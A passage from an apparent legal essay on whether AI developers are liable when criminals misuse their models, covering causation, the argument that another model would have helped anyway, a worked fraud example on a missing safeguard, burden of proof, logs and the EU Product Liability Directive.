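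The result is similar in international law. Albania had to compensate Britain in full for failing to warn the British ships, although someone else may have laid the mines. The International Court of Justice cited that case in 2022 when it explained that one of several contributors to an injury may have to pay for all of it. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, similarly argues that a state using AI in cyber operations can hardly call an attacker's intervention unforeseeable if it exploits a well-known weakness in the AI system, but that an unprecedented form of manipulation might break the causal chain.

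Choi thinks developers have a stronger argument when someone else has retrained the model so that it behaves very differently. This is convincing if the retraining gave the model a dangerous ability it did not have before, but less so if it merely removed safeguards that the developer knew were easy to remove. Choi is not persuaded by the argument that the model itself was the intervening actor. A developer that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls can be responsible even if it did not foresee exactly how the system would cause harm, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

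### Would another model have done just as well?

A developer might admit that it was careless but deny that it caused the harm, arguing that if its model had refused, the criminal could have searched the web or used a competitor's model. Courts should take this argument seriously, since but-for causation depends on what would have happened if the developer had taken care.

The defence works best when the model repeated something that anyone could find in a minute. It is much weaker when the model did work that a web search could not, such as writing and debugging malware over three weeks. The developer also has to show what this criminal would have done, not just what a determined expert could have done, because many people give up after a few refusals. If the criminal had already tried two other chatbots without success, the defence would be almost hopeless.

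A competitor's model may also have had much stronger safeguards, so a criminal could not necessarily have switched from one to another.

Suppose, though, that two developers were equally careless and the criminal used one of their models. If the victim sues that developer, it can argue that the criminal would otherwise have used the other model. Either developer would have this defence because the other was also careless, and the victim would recover nothing.

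In the Bosnian judgment, the Court refused to excuse a state on the ground that its own efforts would have failed, partly because several states might have succeeded together if each had done its duty. This reasoning supported the finding that Serbia had breached its duty, but it did not establish a right to compensation. A national court could still adapt it by asking what would have happened if every developer had taken reasonable care. A developer could then argue that the misuser would have got the same help from a public textbook or a responsibly released model, but not from a model whose developer had been careless. This departs from a strict but-for test, but it would be hard to justify letting careless developers escape liability by pointing to each other's carelessness.

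### An invented example: a missing safeguard

Suppose 1,000 criminals each try to commit a fraud with a hosted model, and every success costs a different victim £100,000. Each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding without a certain safeguard and an 18% chance with it. The developer carelessly leaves the safeguard out.

We would expect 300 people to lose money, compared with 180 if the developer had installed the safeguard. The omission therefore accounts for 120 of the 300 losses, or 40%:

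(0.30 − 0.18) ÷ 0.30 = 0.40

This assumes that the safeguard would never have helped a fraud succeed. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, each has a 40% chance of being among the 120 the safeguard would have protected.

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities that the defendant caused the loss, meaning that this is more likely than not. Proportional liability would instead compensate each victim for a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. If the court reverses the burden of proof, the developer has to prove that the fraud would probably have succeeded anyway.

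| Rule | Each victim receives | The developer pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional liability | £40,000 | £12 million |
| Reversed burden, which the developer meets | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reversed burden, which the developer does not meet | £100,000 | £30 million |

The omission caused £12 million of harm, and the developer pays that amount only under proportional liability. Under the ordinary rule, it pays nothing if the safeguard would have prevented less than half the harm. If the safeguard would have prevented 60%, all 300 victims could recover in full, and the developer would pay £30 million for causing £18 million of harm.

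The victims may still lose if the burden of proof is reversed. A developer that can prove the figures in this example has shown a 60% chance that any particular fraud would have succeeded even with the safeguard, which may be enough to meet its burden. The victims win if the developer has no reliable figures, perhaps because it never tested the safeguard.

Better evidence about individual criminals could change the result. Suppose half the attempts came from novices and half from experts, and each group succeeded 150 times. The safeguard would have reduced the novices' successes to 30 but would not have stopped any of the experts. There is then an 80% chance that a novice's victim lost money because of the omission, while an expert's victim has no claim. It may be possible to tell which kind of criminal was responsible from the developer's logs, which record what users asked and how the model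 answered. A victim without access to the logs can prove only the average chance of 40%, and so loses the claim.

### Should developers that hold the logs carry the burden?

The developer of a hosted model can learn much more about causation than a victim can. It may be able to tell from its logs whether the criminal gave up after earlier refusals or kept looking for a way round them. It can also rerun the conversation with the missing safeguard in place to see whether the model still helps. No comparable test is possible for a military occupation such as that of Ituri. Making the developer prove that the safeguard would have failed would give it a reason to run such tests and keep the results.

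The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

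Another presumption applies when the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive would not help the fraud victims in the example, because it does not cover purely financial loss. If the misuse had injured them, the court would presume causation once they proved that the missing safeguard made the model defective and that their injuries were typical of what the safeguard should have prevented. The developer would then have to rebut the presumption with evidence such as the 60% figure. The presumption for difficult cases might not help someone with a 40% chance, since "likely" may mean more than 50%. The European Commission also proposed a presumption of causation for negligence claims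 about AI, but dropped the proposal in 2025.

There are good reasons not to reverse the burden of proof automatically. A developer has much less power over a criminal than an occupying army has over a district. The developer's logs do not show what the criminal would have done elsewhere after a refusal, so it might have to prove what a stranger was planning. As the example shows, a developer that failed to meet the burden could pay damages of two and a half times the harm it had caused.

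The rule could also affect which records developers keep. Placing the burden of proof only on developers with logs would give them a reason to delete those logs, while always counting missing logs against developers would encourage them to keep everyone's conversations for years. The International Court of Justice does not presume that missing evidence would have supported one side.

Ordering disclosure first, as the Directive does, is therefore better than automatically reversing the burden of proof. A national court could then shift the burden if the developer withheld evidence or had failed to keep records that a competent developer would have kept. Those records should include the results of its safeguard tests and the conversations its systems flagged, but not every conversation. If both sides have produced what they reasonably can and it is still uncertain whether prevention would have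 worked, proportional liability would be the fairest rule. Its main disadvantage is that the parties would rarely agree on the probabilities and would spend a great deal on experts to dispute them. Some American courts already accept this difficulty when a doctor's mistake has deprived a patient of a chance of recovery.

A developer's logs are less useful when prevention depended on someone else's actions. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's records may show what it could have told the police, but not whether officers would have visited the shooter or taken away her guns. The police know more about that than OpenAI does. The province, which is suing on the ground that one call "could have" prevented the shooting, should at least have to explain what would probably have happened after that call. The Court expected the same of the DRC when it claimed compensation for its own electricity company's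 losses.

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with it on their own computers, so there is little reason to make the developer prove what a particular criminal would have done. But the developer does control the tests it runs before release. If it never compared its model with those already available, it should not get the benefit of the doubt when it says that another model would have served just as well.
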